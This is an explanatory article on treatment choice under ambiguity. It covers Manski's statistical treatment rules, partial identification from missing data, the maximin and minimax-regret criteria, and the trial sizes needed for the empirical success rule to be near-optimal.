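# Treatment choice under ambiguity: Manski's statistical treatment rules and the empirical success rule

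## What does the planner have to decide, and why can data leave the answer open?

Treatment choice is the problem of deciding which of several treatments the members of a population should get, given evidence on how other people fared under them. A health service deciding whether to replace an old drug with a new one faces this problem, as does a judge choosing sentences or a ministry running a job-training scheme. Economists and statisticians treat it as a branch of decision theory. Much of the current theory goes back to Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, who calls the decision maker "the planner" and has spent some thirty years studying what a planner can reasonably do when the evidence does not show which treatment is best. The obvious choice is to give everyone the treatment with the best average result in the sample, which is called the empirical success rule.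 A large part of the theory concerns when this rule is good and what to use instead when it is not.

Manski drew on older ideas. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory of "statistical decision functions", which map data directly to actions, and published the full treatise in 1950. Leonard Savage thought Wald's worst-case criterion far too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed judging a decision by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible. Research on the subject then declined. Econometricians had never really taken it up, even though Trygve Haavelmo, who gave their field its probabilistic foundations, used to go hiking with Wald (Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*). Manski came to the subject through his work in the 1990s on bounds, the ranges of treatment effects that incomplete data leave open. Manski (2000), in *Identification problems and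 decisions under ambiguity*, connected those bounds with decision theory, and Manski (2004), in *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, added Wald's methods for finite samples. Opocher (2026), in the review *Producing Policy Recommendations*, dates the present literature from the 2004 paper.

### The decision itself

A planner faces a large population and two treatments, A, which is already in use, and B, which is new. Each person has two potential outcomes, one under A and one under B, and only one of them will happen. The planner assigns each outcome a welfare value. For a physician's patients, welfare might be health after treatment minus the cost of the treatment, in comparable units, as Manski (2005) proposes in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*. For a judge, welfare might fall with reoffending and with the cost of the sentence.

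Let α be the population's average welfare if everyone gets A, and β its average welfare if everyone gets B. A planner who gives B to a randomly chosen share δ of the population, and A to the rest, achieves

W(δ) = α(1 − δ) + βδ = α + (β − α)δ

in the notation of Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. This is a straight line in δ, so the best δ sits at one end. If β is larger than α, everyone should get B; if it is smaller, no one should. The difference β − α is the average treatment effect, and the best choice depends only on its sign. Its size matters for how much a mistake costs.

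A positive effect does not mean that B is good for everybody. Suppose that out of every hundred patients thirty would recover only under B and twenty only under A. The effect is then +0.10 in recovery rates, and a planner who cannot tell these patients apart in advance does best to give B to all of them, including the twenty it harms. (If the planner does observe age or test results, the same problem comes up within each group of similar people.)

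The simplicity comes from four assumptions. The planner cares about the average outcome, not about who is worst off. The budget does not limit which treatments the planner can assign. One person's outcome does not depend on what other people receive, which rules out most vaccines against contagious disease. The people in the study respond to treatment as the people to be treated would, an assumption that Manski calls optimistic in the 2005 book. He accepts it at the start because the problem is hard enough even with it.

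### Sampling error and identification

So the planner needs to know only the sign of β − α. Sampling error is the familiar reason the planner might not know it. In a randomised trial with no dropout, 100 patients in each arm and recovery rates near one half, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so sampling error can easily exceed a true effect of 3 points. With 10,000 patients in each arm, the standard error is 0.7 points. A large enough trial will reveal the sign of any effect that is not exactly zero.

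Identification problems do not go away as the sample grows. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated them from sampling problems with a thought experiment. He supposed that the researcher knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if the sample were infinite, and asked what remains unknown. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, stresses that more data of the same kind cannot help with whatever remains. Learning more requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Often the full distribution would confine the effect to a range without determining its exact value. Econometricians then say that the effect is partially identified, and they call the range its identified interval.

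Every study of treatments has an identification problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took A would have done on B. Randomisation deals with this by assigning treatments by chance, so that patients on B can stand in for what patients on A would have experienced. It no longer suffices when patients drop out before anyone measures their outcomes, which is common. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) describe missing outcome data as a plague on randomised experiments, and note that the usual remedies rest on assumptions that may not be credible.

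In this example with invented numbers, a patient either recovers (1) or does not (0). In each arm, 80% of patients stay and 20% drop out for unknown reasons. Of those who stay, 50% recover on A and 65% on B. Let α be the recovery rate if everybody took A. The patients who stayed and recovered make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of arm A. Without assumptions about the dropouts, α could be anywhere from 0.40, if none of them recovered, to 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, if all of them did. The same arithmetic for B gives a range from 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to 0.52 + 0.20 = 0.72.

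The effect β − α is smallest when B is at its lowest and A at its highest, and largest the other way round:

lowest: 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08

highest: 0.72 − 0.40 = +0.32

The identified interval runs from 8 points worse to 32 points better. It contains zero, so the planner does not know which treatment is better. Its width, 0.40, is the sum of the two missing shares. The same formula holds for any outcome between 0 and 1, as Manski shows in his lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. If the trial were a hundred times larger, the planner would know the four numbers in the bounds more precisely, but a fifth of the new patients would also drop out, so the interval would stay the same.

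Data with missing outcomes can still show which treatment is better if few patients drop out. With the same recovery rates as before among those who stay, and an equal dropout share m in the two arms, the lowest possible effect is 0.15 − 1.15m, which is positive when m is below about 13%. At 5% dropout, the interval runs from about +0.09 to +0.19, so B is better whatever happened to the missing patients.

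With 20% dropout, a planner who adopts B because it leads by 15 points among the patients who stayed is assuming that the dropouts fared just like the patients who stayed in the same arm. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It may be true, but it is also plausible that patients on B leave because side effects are making them worse, while patients on A stop turning up because they feel fine. The trial's data can't show which explanation is right, because the two differ only in outcomes that nobody recorded.

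A planner can make assumptions that narrow the range of possible outcomes without reducing it to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of three clinicians whose records separately place the survival rate under a treatment in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If it is credible that the three groups of patients would survive at the same rate, that rate must lie in all three intervals, and so in [0.5, 0.6]. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], doesn't narrow the range further. A planner can also collect better data. The method of Coppock and colleagues combines worst-case bounds with double sampling, in which researchers make a second, harder attempt to reach a random subset of the people whose outcomes are missing.

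People have long disliked wide intervals. Manski recounts in the 2026 paper that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but that by 1977 Cochran had lost enthusiasm for it because the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. The complaint is reasonable, but the width only reflects how much data is missing, and narrowing the interval requires an assumption or new data.

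The problem is worse without randomisation. Suppose the planner has only records of people who received A or B for unknown reasons, along with all their outcomes. Let p be the share who got B. In the case least favourable to B, everybody who got B would have done well on A, and nobody who got A would have done well on B. B's success rate in the whole population is then at most p, and A's is at least p, so the lowest possible effect of choosing B over A is never above zero. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that the highest possible effect is never below zero. The interval therefore always contains zero, however many records there are and whatever they contain. *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* (Manski, 1999) proves this for any outcome with known limits. The records halve the width of the range of possible effects from 2 to 1, but on their own they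 cannot determine the sign of the effect.

### States of nature and ambiguity

In decision theory, a state of nature is one full description of how the population would respond to each treatment, and the state space is the set of all states the planner thinks possible. If the planner in the trial with dropouts knew the exact distribution of the data, a pair (α, β) would be enough to describe a state. The state space would then be a rectangle, with α from 0.40 to 0.60 and β from 0.52 to 0.72. Some points in the rectangle favour A and others favour B. The planner constructs the state space, which should rest on evidence and credible theory, and it includes only possibilities that somebody has thought of.

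A finite sample helps the planner less than knowing the exact distribution would. It ordinarily does not remove any state from the state space, because almost any sample could occur by chance in almost any state, though it is more likely in some states than in others.

The planner faces ambiguity when different states in the state space call for different treatments and no credible probabilities over the states are available. Manski took the word from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 contrasted a draw from an urn with a known mix of colours with a draw from an urn whose mix is unknown. Sampling uncertainty is like the known urn, because the planner can calculate, for any given state, the probability that a random sample will mislead. Uncertainty about which state is true is like the unknown urn. A Bayesian would say that the planner should form subjective probabilities anyway. If those probabilities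 were spread evenly over the rectangle, the expected effect would be +0.12 and the planner would choose B. Manski replies that this settles the choice only for planners who find such probabilities credible, and that a planner who knows nothing about why patients dropped out has little to base them on.

### Treatment rules and regret

Following Wald, Manski evaluates procedures rather than single decisions. A statistical treatment rule is a function that maps each possible data set to the share of the population that will get B. Examples include "everybody gets B if B did better in the trial", "everybody gets B if the difference passes a significance test", and "80% get B whatever the data". The planner chooses the rule before seeing the data and judges it by its average performance over all possible samples.

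For a given state, let q be the average share of the population that the rule assigns to B across those samples. The expected welfare of the rule is α + (β − α)q. Its regret is the welfare of the best treatment in that state minus this expected welfare:

if B is better: regret = (β − α) × (1 − q)

if A is better: regret = (α − β) × q

When the rule always treats everyone alike, q is the probability that it selects B. Regret is then the loss from a wrong choice times the probability of making one.

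As B's advantage over A grows, a trial is less likely to lead the planner to the wrong treatment, but each mistake does more harm. Suppose the planner knows that half of all patients recover on A, tries B on ten randomly drawn patients, and adopts it if six or more recover. If B's true recovery rate is 0.51, the planner wrongly keeps A about 60% of the time, but each mistake lowers the recovery rate by only 0.01, so regret is 0.006, or roughly one lost recovery in 170 patients. If the true rate is 0.9, a mistake would lower the recovery rate by 0.4, but its probability is only 0.0016, so regret is below 0.001. At 0.6, the planner errs 37% of the time, less often than at 0.51, but each mistake lowers the recovery rate by 0.1, so regret is higher, at 0.037.

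The planner does not know the true state and so has to consider a rule's regret in every state of the state space. Regret shows exactly how sampling error differs from partial identification. With complete follow-up, a sensible rule's probability of a wrong choice, and so its regret, approaches zero as the sample grows in any state where the treatments differ. With dropouts, one corner of the rectangle is the state in which the missing patients on A all recovered and none of those on B did, so α = 0.60 and β = 0.52. In the opposite corner the reverse happened, so α = 0.40 and β = 0.72. The recorded data have exactly the same distribution in both states, so any rule has the same q in both. Its regret is 0.08q in the first state, where A is better, and 0.32(1 − q) in the second, where B is better. No value of q makes both regrets zero, and sample size appears in neither expression.

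## How should one choose when even unlimited data do not settle the sign?

In the trial with dropouts, some regret remains however many patients enrol. To study this problem without sampling error, suppose the planner knows everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and that this places the effect between a negative number L and a positive number U. Manski studied this case in 2000.

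Most of what follows uses a simpler example than the dropout trial. The planner knows from long use that treatment A cures 30% of patients. Treatment B is new, and the credible evidence shows only that its cure rate is between 10% and 90%. The difference in cure rates, B minus A, therefore lies between L = −0.2 and U = 0.6.

Giving B to a larger share of patients does better in every state where B is superior and worse in every state where A is, so no share is plainly a mistake. Manski concluded in 1999 that the question of how to choose in such cases "has no unambiguously correct answer". Decision theorists offer criteria that replace the unknown welfare with something the planner can calculate. The main three are expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret. In this example, they can lead a planner to give B to everyone, no one, or three patients in four.

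### Averaging over the possibilities

A Bayesian planner assigns probabilities to the possible effects and maximises average welfare. If τ is the effect, welfare is 0.3 + τd, so average welfare is 0.3 plus d times the mean of τ. This is again a straight line in d, so the planner treats everybody if the mean effect is positive and nobody if it is negative. If the probabilities are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.6, the mean is +0.2 and everybody gets B.

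The planner's choice can depend heavily on the probabilities, which by assumption no data of the available kind can settle. Suppose the planner considers only the two extremes and gives the good one a probability p. Averaged over the two, the mean effect is 0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.8p − 0.2, which is positive when p is above one quarter. A planner who puts p at 24% therefore treats no one, while one who puts it at 26% treats the whole population. Applied researchers often in effect adopt an extreme prior. They assume a convenient value for whatever they can't observe (for instance, that dropouts fared like everyone else) and then optimise as if it were true, as a Bayesian would with all the probability on one state.

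A Bayesian planner may also divide the population if equal gains in the cure rate count for less as the rate rises. Suppose the planner values the logarithm of the cure rate and thinks the two extremes equally likely. Treating everybody gives a cure rate of 0.9 or 0.1, treating nobody gives 0.3 for certain, and treating half gives 0.6 or 0.2. With equal probabilities, ranking by the average logarithm is the same as ranking by the product of the two possible rates. The products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.12, so treating half is better than treating all or none. Manski compares this to a risk-averse investor who holds a mixed portfolio.

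### Guarding against the worst

Wald suggested that planners without probabilities use maximin, which means choosing the option whose lowest possible welfare is highest. In the example, the lowest welfare is 0.3 − 0.2d, which falls as d rises, so the planner treats no one. This choice does not depend on the upper limit U, so it would be the same if B could cure 99% of patients instead of 90%.

When both treatments are uncertain and both could be at their lowest values together, the maximin planner chooses the one with the higher lower bound, whether or not it is the status quo. In the trial with dropouts, A's recovery rate is at least 0.40 and B's is at least 0.52, so the planner gives B to everyone. The planner keeps the status quo when its value is known and the new treatment might be worse.

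In that situation, a maximin planner keeps the known treatment whatever happens in the trial. The planner in the earlier example tries B on ten patients, knowing that half of all patients recover on A. The most cautious rule that could ever lead to adoption is to adopt B only if all ten recover. This rule does worst when B's recovery rate is about 0.45, where the chance that all ten recover is about 0.0004 and the expected loss is under two recoveries per 100,000 patients. Refusing B regardless of the trial never loses anything compared with A, so its worst case is better and the maximin planner prefers it. Enlarging the trial makes no difference, because any rule that sometimes adopts B has some chance of adopting it when it is slightly worse, so the maximin planner would prescribe A even if all of a thousand patients recovered on B.

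This was part of Savage's case against the criterion in 1951, because he thought it absurd for a decision maker to behave as though in complete ignorance after any amount of relevant experiment. Manski's 2004 paper derived the result for a new treatment compared with a status quo of known value. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, proved a general version that also covers effects the data only bound. In their version, never adopting B is maximin optimal if B is no better than A in at least one possible state, and if the lowest welfare A could yield over all states equals the lowest it could yield over the states where B is no better.

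In a state where B is no better than A, no rule can do better than keeping A. So no rule can guarantee more than A's lowest welfare over those states. By the condition, this equals A's lowest welfare over all states, and always keeping A guarantees at least that much.

When the planner knows A's welfare, the condition holds because A yields the same in every state. It fails in the rectangle from the dropout trial, where A's recovery rate could be as low as 0.40 but is at least 0.52 in the states where B is no better. This is why the maximin planner could choose B. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that when both treatments could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically has the same minimum, so maximin gives no guidance.

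Manski points out that maximin is right for a player in a competitive game whose opponent moves second and wants to do as much damage as possible. A disease is not such an opponent, but a planner might still insist on protection against the worst case, which Manski regards as a matter of personal taste.

### Balancing two regrets

A minimax-regret planner makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. If the effect τ is positive, regret is τ(1 − d), which is largest when τ = U:

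largest regret if B is better: U(1 − d)

If the effect is negative, regret is −τd, which is largest when τ = L:

largest regret if A is better: −Ld

The first expression falls from U to zero as d goes from 0 to 1, and the second rises from zero to −L. Maximum regret is whichever is larger, so it is smallest where the two lines cross:

U(1 − d) = −Ld

U = (U − L)d

d = U/(U − L)

Maximum regret at this share is −LU/(U − L). With L = −0.2 and U = 0.6, the share is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

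| Share given B | Regret if B is better by 0.6 | Regret if B is worse by 0.2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In this example, keeping everybody on A risks 60 lost recoveries per hundred patients, treating everybody with B risks 20, and the best split, which keeps a quarter of patients on A, risks 15. Switching everybody from A to B therefore reduces the possible loss by 40, while keeping a quarter on A reduces it by only 5 more.

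The same formula applies when A's value is uncertain too, with U now the most by which B could be better than A and −L the most by which A could be better than B. If L is zero or more, the planner gives B to everybody, and if U is zero or less, to nobody. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when the planner knows the interval, no other share has a maximum regret as low.

A Bayesian planner whose prior gives the good extreme a probability of one quarter expects an effect of zero on average and is indifferent between all shares. That prior is also the most damaging. If an imaginary opponent drew the effect from it, the planner's expected regret would be 0.15 whatever share the planner chose. In game theory, a share of 0.75 is the planner's equilibrium strategy against this opponent, and much of the later literature finds minimax-regret rules by solving such games.

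The planner has avoided choosing a prior, but the share now depends only on the endpoints of the interval, and the planner's beliefs about the values between them have no influence. If someone shows convincingly that B can't cure more than half of patients, U drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and the share drops from 75% to 50%. An interval from −0.02 to 0.06 also gives 75%, since only the ratio of U to −L matters, though the most the planner can then lose is ten times smaller. Someone who thinks the extremes are barely possible will find it hard to accept that they determine the share, and Bayesians make a broader version of this complaint.

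For missing outcomes, the formula becomes quite simple. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, restates a rule that Manski published the same year. Let m be the share of missing patients, the same for both treatments, and let g be B's lead among the patients whose outcomes the planner can see. The effect then lies within m on either side of (1 − m)g, so

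d = 1/2 + (1 − m)g/(2m)

if this lies between 0 and 1. The planner starts from an even split and moves towards whichever treatment leads among the observed patients, by less and less as more outcomes go missing. In the trial with dropouts, m is 0.2 and g is 0.15, so 80% of patients get B and maximum regret is 0.064. If half the patients had dropped out, the share would be 57.5%. At 13% dropout or less it reaches 100%.

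This planner's maximum regret is highest when neither treatment leads. The planner then splits patients evenly between the two, and maximum regret is m/2, or 10 recoveries per hundred patients when 20% of the data are missing. Stoye shows that no rule chosen before seeing the data can guarantee regret below m/2, however large the sample.

### Dividing the population

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) argues for deliberately treating identical patients differently, which few health services do. It imagines an epidemic in which everybody in a community will catch x-pox, a disease that is always fatal without treatment. There are two treatments. One of them works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same drug, in which case the whole community lives or the whole community dies, or it can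 give each drug to half the people and be certain that half survive. Splitting the drugs lets the community hedge, which no single patient can do because each takes only one drug.

Here U is 1 and L is −1, so the minimax-regret share is one half. Manski says that one can reasonably argue for either alternative. An agency that tosses one fair coin and gives everybody the same drug has the same expected number of survivors, in each state, as one that splits the population equally. Montiel Olea and colleagues observe that their analysis applies both to dividing a population and to randomising once for all of it. So when welfare is just the average outcome, minimax regret supports randomising but gives no reason to prefer the certain loss of half the community to an even chance of losing everyone.

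One reason to prefer the split is that the planner may consider a catastrophe worse than proportionally bad. If welfare is a continuous increasing function of the average outcome, of whatever shape, Manski shows that the minimax-regret allocation still divides the population whenever the planner faces ambiguity. The shares do change. In the example with cure rates of 30% and 10–90%, a planner who values the logarithm of the cure rate gives B to half the patients instead of three quarters. (Maximin planners act the same in either case, since they only compare worst outcomes and never need to know by how much they differ.)

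The other reason is learning. If x-pox comes in two waves and the planner splits the first between the two drugs, half of that wave dies, but everyone in the second can get the drug that worked. Manski extends this idea with the adaptive minimax-regret rule, under which the planner recalculates the minimax-regret share in each period from the bounds available at the time. His example is a school district with a new summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Without the programme, pupils complete 2.7 of the four grades on average. With it, the average could at first be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the share of pupils initially assigned to the programme is (4 − 2.7)/4 = 0.325. A year later, 90% of the pupils in the programme have completed their first grade. With three grades still to come, their average must end up between 0.9 and 3.9.

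| Years of results | Bounds on grades completed with the programme | Share of new pupils who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

The district gives each group of pupils the allocation that is best for that group by the minimax-regret standard, so early pupils never sacrifice anything for later ones. Manski contrasts this with drug trials, in which typically two to three thousand volunteers receive the new drug while the patient population may run to millions. These trials are also short, so researchers often measure stand-ins for health, such as cholesterol. Manski separately proposes that the US Food and Drug Administration grant partial approval, allowing wider use of a drug as evidence on its health effects gets stronger.

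The argument from learning is limited, though. When the planner knows the status quo well, as the school district does, giving the new treatment to everyone would be as informative as giving it to a third. A planner learns nothing only by giving it to no one, and a maximin planner would do that forever. Dividing the pupils lets the district learn with less risk, but learning doesn't require treating a third of them. In a large district a few thousand would be enough, so the 0.325 comes entirely from balancing the regrets of the first group.

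#### Equal treatment

Manski reports that nobody objects when he recommends diversified investments or production plans, but that his proposal to diversify the treatment of people has been controversial. The objection is that equals should receive equal treatment, and that a patient who got the worse drug by lottery has a complaint that can't be answered by pointing to average welfare. He replies that the principle can be applied either before or after the lottery. Patients are treated equally beforehand, because they have the same chance of each drug, but unequally afterward, because they receive different drugs.

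Manski concedes that democracies ordinarily follow the second reading of equal treatment. People with the same income and deductions owe the same tax, and an equal chance of a low bill would not satisfy them. The exceptions he lists include random tax audits, jury service, airport screening and the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Most of these are weak precedents for dividing patients between treatments. A court needs twelve jurors and cannot use the whole town, while a health service could give everyone the same drug. The closest case on his list is the randomised trial, which medical ethics permits only when nobody knows which treatment is better. Manski calls this condition practically a synonym for ambiguity. But trial patients volunteer, whereas patients might have no way to decline if a health service divided its whole population between treatments.

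Manski accepts that a society may insist on equal treatment after the fact and give up the advantages of diversifying. Dividing the population can also be pointless, as with carbon policy, because households under different policies would still live in the same climate.

A planner who has to treat everyone alike faces a maximum regret of −L from giving everyone B and U from giving no one B. The planner should therefore choose B when U exceeds −L, which means when the midpoint of the interval is positive. If equal shares of patients drop out of both arms, the midpoint is (1 − m)g, which has the same sign as B's lead among the patients who stayed. This planner then makes the same choice as one who trusts the observed averages, without having to assume that the dropouts fared like the patients who stayed. In the trial with 20% dropout, the planner gives everyone B, with a maximum regret of 0.08,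 compared with 0.064 for the best split. When the arms lose different shares of patients, the midpoint and the observed lead can have opposite signs, so the two planners may choose differently.

### More than two treatments

With two treatments and an uncertain sign, the minimax-regret planner always divides the population between them. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye, 2007) solves the problem for any finite number of treatments and finds that with three or more undominated treatments, the planner may give everyone the same one.

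A third drug for x-pox shows how this can happen. Suppose it is certain to save 60% of patients, whichever of the original two drugs works. Giving it to everyone has a regret of 0.4 in both states, because the right drug would have saved all of them. Splitting the community evenly between the original drugs has a regret of 0.5 in both. Combining the third drug with an even split of the others gives a regret between 0.4 and 0.5, and favouring one of the original drugs raises regret in the state where that drug fails. So the minimax-regret planner gives everyone the third drug, although one of the original drugs is better in each state. Regret depends on which other treatments are available, and in 1954 Herman Chernoff objected to the minimax-regret criterion for this reason. A health service with several drugs to choose from can't assume that it should divide its patients just because it doesn't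 know which drug is best.

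## What is the empirical success rule, and how is its closeness to optimal measured?

The planner in the previous section faced no sampling error. In a sound randomised trial, sampling error is the only problem, because researchers draw subjects at random from the population the planner will treat, assign them to treatments at random and record every outcome. The worse treatment can still have better results in the trial by chance.

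A planner who uses the empirical success rule computes average welfare in each arm of the trial and gives everyone the treatment with the higher average. The size of the lead and its statistical significance do not affect the choice.

If the averages are equal, the rule gives each treatment to half the population. This matters in very small trials. Suppose a trial has one patient on each treatment, A never works, and B works half the time. The trial is tied whenever B's patient fails. A planner who gave everyone A after a tie would miss B half the time, losing 50 recoveries per hundred patients when that happened, so regret would be 0.25. Splitting the population evenly after a tie halves regret to 0.125.

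The empirical success rule compares average welfare, which need not be the trial's headline outcome. Manski worked out much of the theory in this section with Aleksey Tetenov, an economist at the University of Geneva. Their 2019 paper, *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, considers melanoma patients who can have their lymph nodes removed or have doctors monitor the nodes by ultrasound. Removal can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling. The paper scores a patient 1 for surviving three years and 0 for dying, and subtracts 0.2 for lymphedema, a figure based on asking patients how bad the condition is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% survive after surgery but 30% get lymphedema, while 85% survive under observation and none get lymphedema. Surgery scores 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.84 and observation scores 0.85, so the planner chooses observation. With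 a weight of 0.1, surgery would score 0.87 and be chosen instead, so the weight needs to be justified.

With several treatments, the planner again picks the one with the highest average outcome and divides the population equally among any that tie. Regret is the sum, over the inferior treatments, of each one's shortfall times the probability that the planner picks it. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, consider a trial with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four drugs. In one scenario, 25% of patients die under standard care, and 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% die under the four drugs. The planner picks the best drug after 93% of trials, the second-best after 7%, and almost never anything else. The second-best drug leads to five more deaths per hundred patients than the best, so regret is 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0035.

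### Near optimality

No rule based on a finite sample can choose the best treatment every time in every state. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, ask for something weaker, and published a shorter version the next year as *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*. They call a rule ε-optimal if its expected welfare comes within a stated small number ε of the best treatment's welfare in every state of nature:

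expected welfare ≥ max(α, β) − ε

Moving the terms around gives

max(α, β) − expected welfare ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the rule's regret, so a rule is ε-optimal if and only if its maximum regret over all states is at most ε. Measuring how close the empirical success rule comes to optimal therefore requires finding the state in which its regret is largest.

### The worst case under a bell curve

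Averages over many independent people nearly follow a normal distribution. So suppose that the estimated effect is normally distributed around the true effect τ, with standard error σ, and that B is truly better. The planner errs when the estimate falls below zero, which is τ/σ standard errors below its centre. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

regret = τ × Φ(−τ/σ)

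By symmetry the same formula holds, with the size of the effect in place of τ, when A is better. Let h = τ/σ be the effect measured in standard errors. Then

regret = σ × hΦ(−h)

The standard error only sets the scale, so what remains is to find the highest value of hΦ(−h).

| True effect in standard errors (h) | Probability of choosing the worse treatment | Regret in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
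| 0.25 | 0.401 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The slope of hΦ(−h) is Φ(−h) − hφ(h), where φ(h) is the height of the bell curve at h. A slightly larger effect increases the loss from each error (the first term) but makes errors rarer (the second). The two terms cancel at h ≈ 0.75, so the rule's maximum regret is about 0.17σ. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) and *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) arrive at the same constant. In this worst state, the effect is smaller than its standard error, so few researchers would expect the trial to detect it.

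In a trial with 100 patients per arm and a yes-or-no outcome, σ is largest when both success rates are near one half. Each arm then contributes a variance of 0.25/100, so σ = √0.005 ≈ 0.071. The formula puts maximum regret at 0.17 × 0.071 ≈ 0.012, reached when the true effect is about 0.053. The 2020 paper on COVID-19 drugs gives the exact figure, since with yes-or-no outcomes a computer can go through every possible trial result for a fine grid of success rates. The maximum is 0.0120, when the two mortality rates are 0.527 and 0.473 and the planner chooses the worse drug 22.6% of the time. Following the empirical success rule after a trial of this size therefore leads to at most about 12 more deaths per thousand later patients than the better treatment would, averaged over the trial's possible results.

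The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so maximum regret for a yes-or-no outcome is about 0.12/√n with n patients per arm, and halving it takes four times as many patients. Exact calculation gives 0.0269 at 20 patients per arm, 0.0054 at 500 and 0.0012 at 10,000. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a maximum regret of 0.01 at 145 patients per arm.

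In very small trials the bell-curve approximation is poor and tends to understate regret. With one patient per arm, the formula gives a maximum regret of 0.120, but the correct value is 0.125, as in the example of ties. In that example the probability of error is exactly (1 − τ)/2, so regret is τ(1 − τ)/2, which is highest at τ = 0.5.

### A bound for any limited outcome

Exact calculation gets difficult for the many outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as days in hospital, earnings, or a welfare score that combines several things. In 2004 Manski gave a bound that requires only a limit, V, on how far apart two people's outcomes can be. V is 1 for survival and 100 for an exam marked out of 100.

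Let D be the amount by which the sample overstates the worse treatment's performance relative to the better one's. On average D is zero. The planner can choose the worse treatment only if D is at least as large as the true effect τ, because otherwise the better treatment still has the higher sample average. The probability of choosing the worse treatment is therefore at most the probability that D is at least τ.

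The statistician Wassily Hoeffding answered it in 1963. Each of the 2n people in the trial can shift D by at most V/n, and D becomes large only if most of them happen to push it the same way. To put a number on this, pick any positive c and consider the quantity exp(c(D − τ)), where exp(x) means e to the power x. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever D ≥ τ, so its average is at least the probability that D ≥ τ. Because D is a sum of 2n independent pieces, the average of exp(cD) is a product of 2n factors, and Hoeffding showed that none of them exceeds exp(c²V²/(8n²)). Multiplying them together gives

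probability of error ≤ exp(−cτ + c²V²/(4n))

This holds for every c. The choice c = 2nτ/V² makes the right-hand side smallest and leaves

probability of error ≤ exp(−nτ²/V²)

Manski's step was to multiply this by the size of the effect, which turns it into a bound on regret:

regret ≤ τ × exp(−nτ²/V²)

The right-hand side peaks at τ = V/√(2n), where it equals

V/√(2en) ≈ 0.43 × V/√n

To guarantee that maximum regret is no more than ε, set this equal to ε and solve for n:

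n ≥ (V/ε)²/(2e) ≈ 0.184 × (V/ε)²

This guarantee holds in every state of nature, whatever the distribution of outcomes within the range, but it requires large samples. Manski and Tetenov compare it with exact calculations for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Largest regret allowed (ε) | Patients per arm needed, exact | Patients per arm that the bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 1,840 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 205 |
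| 0.05 | 6 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 19 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 9 |

The bell-curve formula, 0.12/√n, reproduces every number in the exact column once n is rounded up to a whole patient.

Most of the excess comes from the bound on the probability of error. For yes-or-no outcomes with success rates near one half, this bound is exp(−h²/2), where h is again the effect in standard errors. At h = 0 the bound is 1, although a planner choosing between two equally good treatments picks each of them half the time. At h = 1 the bound is 0.61, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, while the true probability is 0.16. Manski and Tetenov mention a sharper inequality that could lower the bound on regret by up to 23.5% in large samples, which would still leave it well above the exact value.

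The gap is wider when outcomes vary less. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15, a trial with 100 pupils per arm has σ = 2.1 marks, and 0.17σ is about 0.4 marks. The bound is 4.3 marks because it allows for the possibility that every pupil scores either 0 or 100. A planner with good reason to trust the smaller spread would waste money on the larger trial. The bound is more useful when that trust is misplaced, for instance if a drug kills one patient in a thousand and a trial of a hundred will usually include no such death.

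### How small should ε be?

The table raises a question about how to choose ε, since a test on one person is not enough to license a drug. Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε to the minimum clinically meaningful difference, the smallest gap in average outcomes that doctors think matters. They cite a hypertension trial whose researchers put this difference at 0.15. At that value of ε, a trial with one patient per arm meets the standard.

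This use of the number is lenient, because a ceiling of 0.15 on regret allows much larger losses if they are rare enough. In the one-patient trial, the worst case is a treatment that is 50 points worse, which the planner picks a quarter of the time. A doctor who thinks 15 points matter would be unlikely to accept that.

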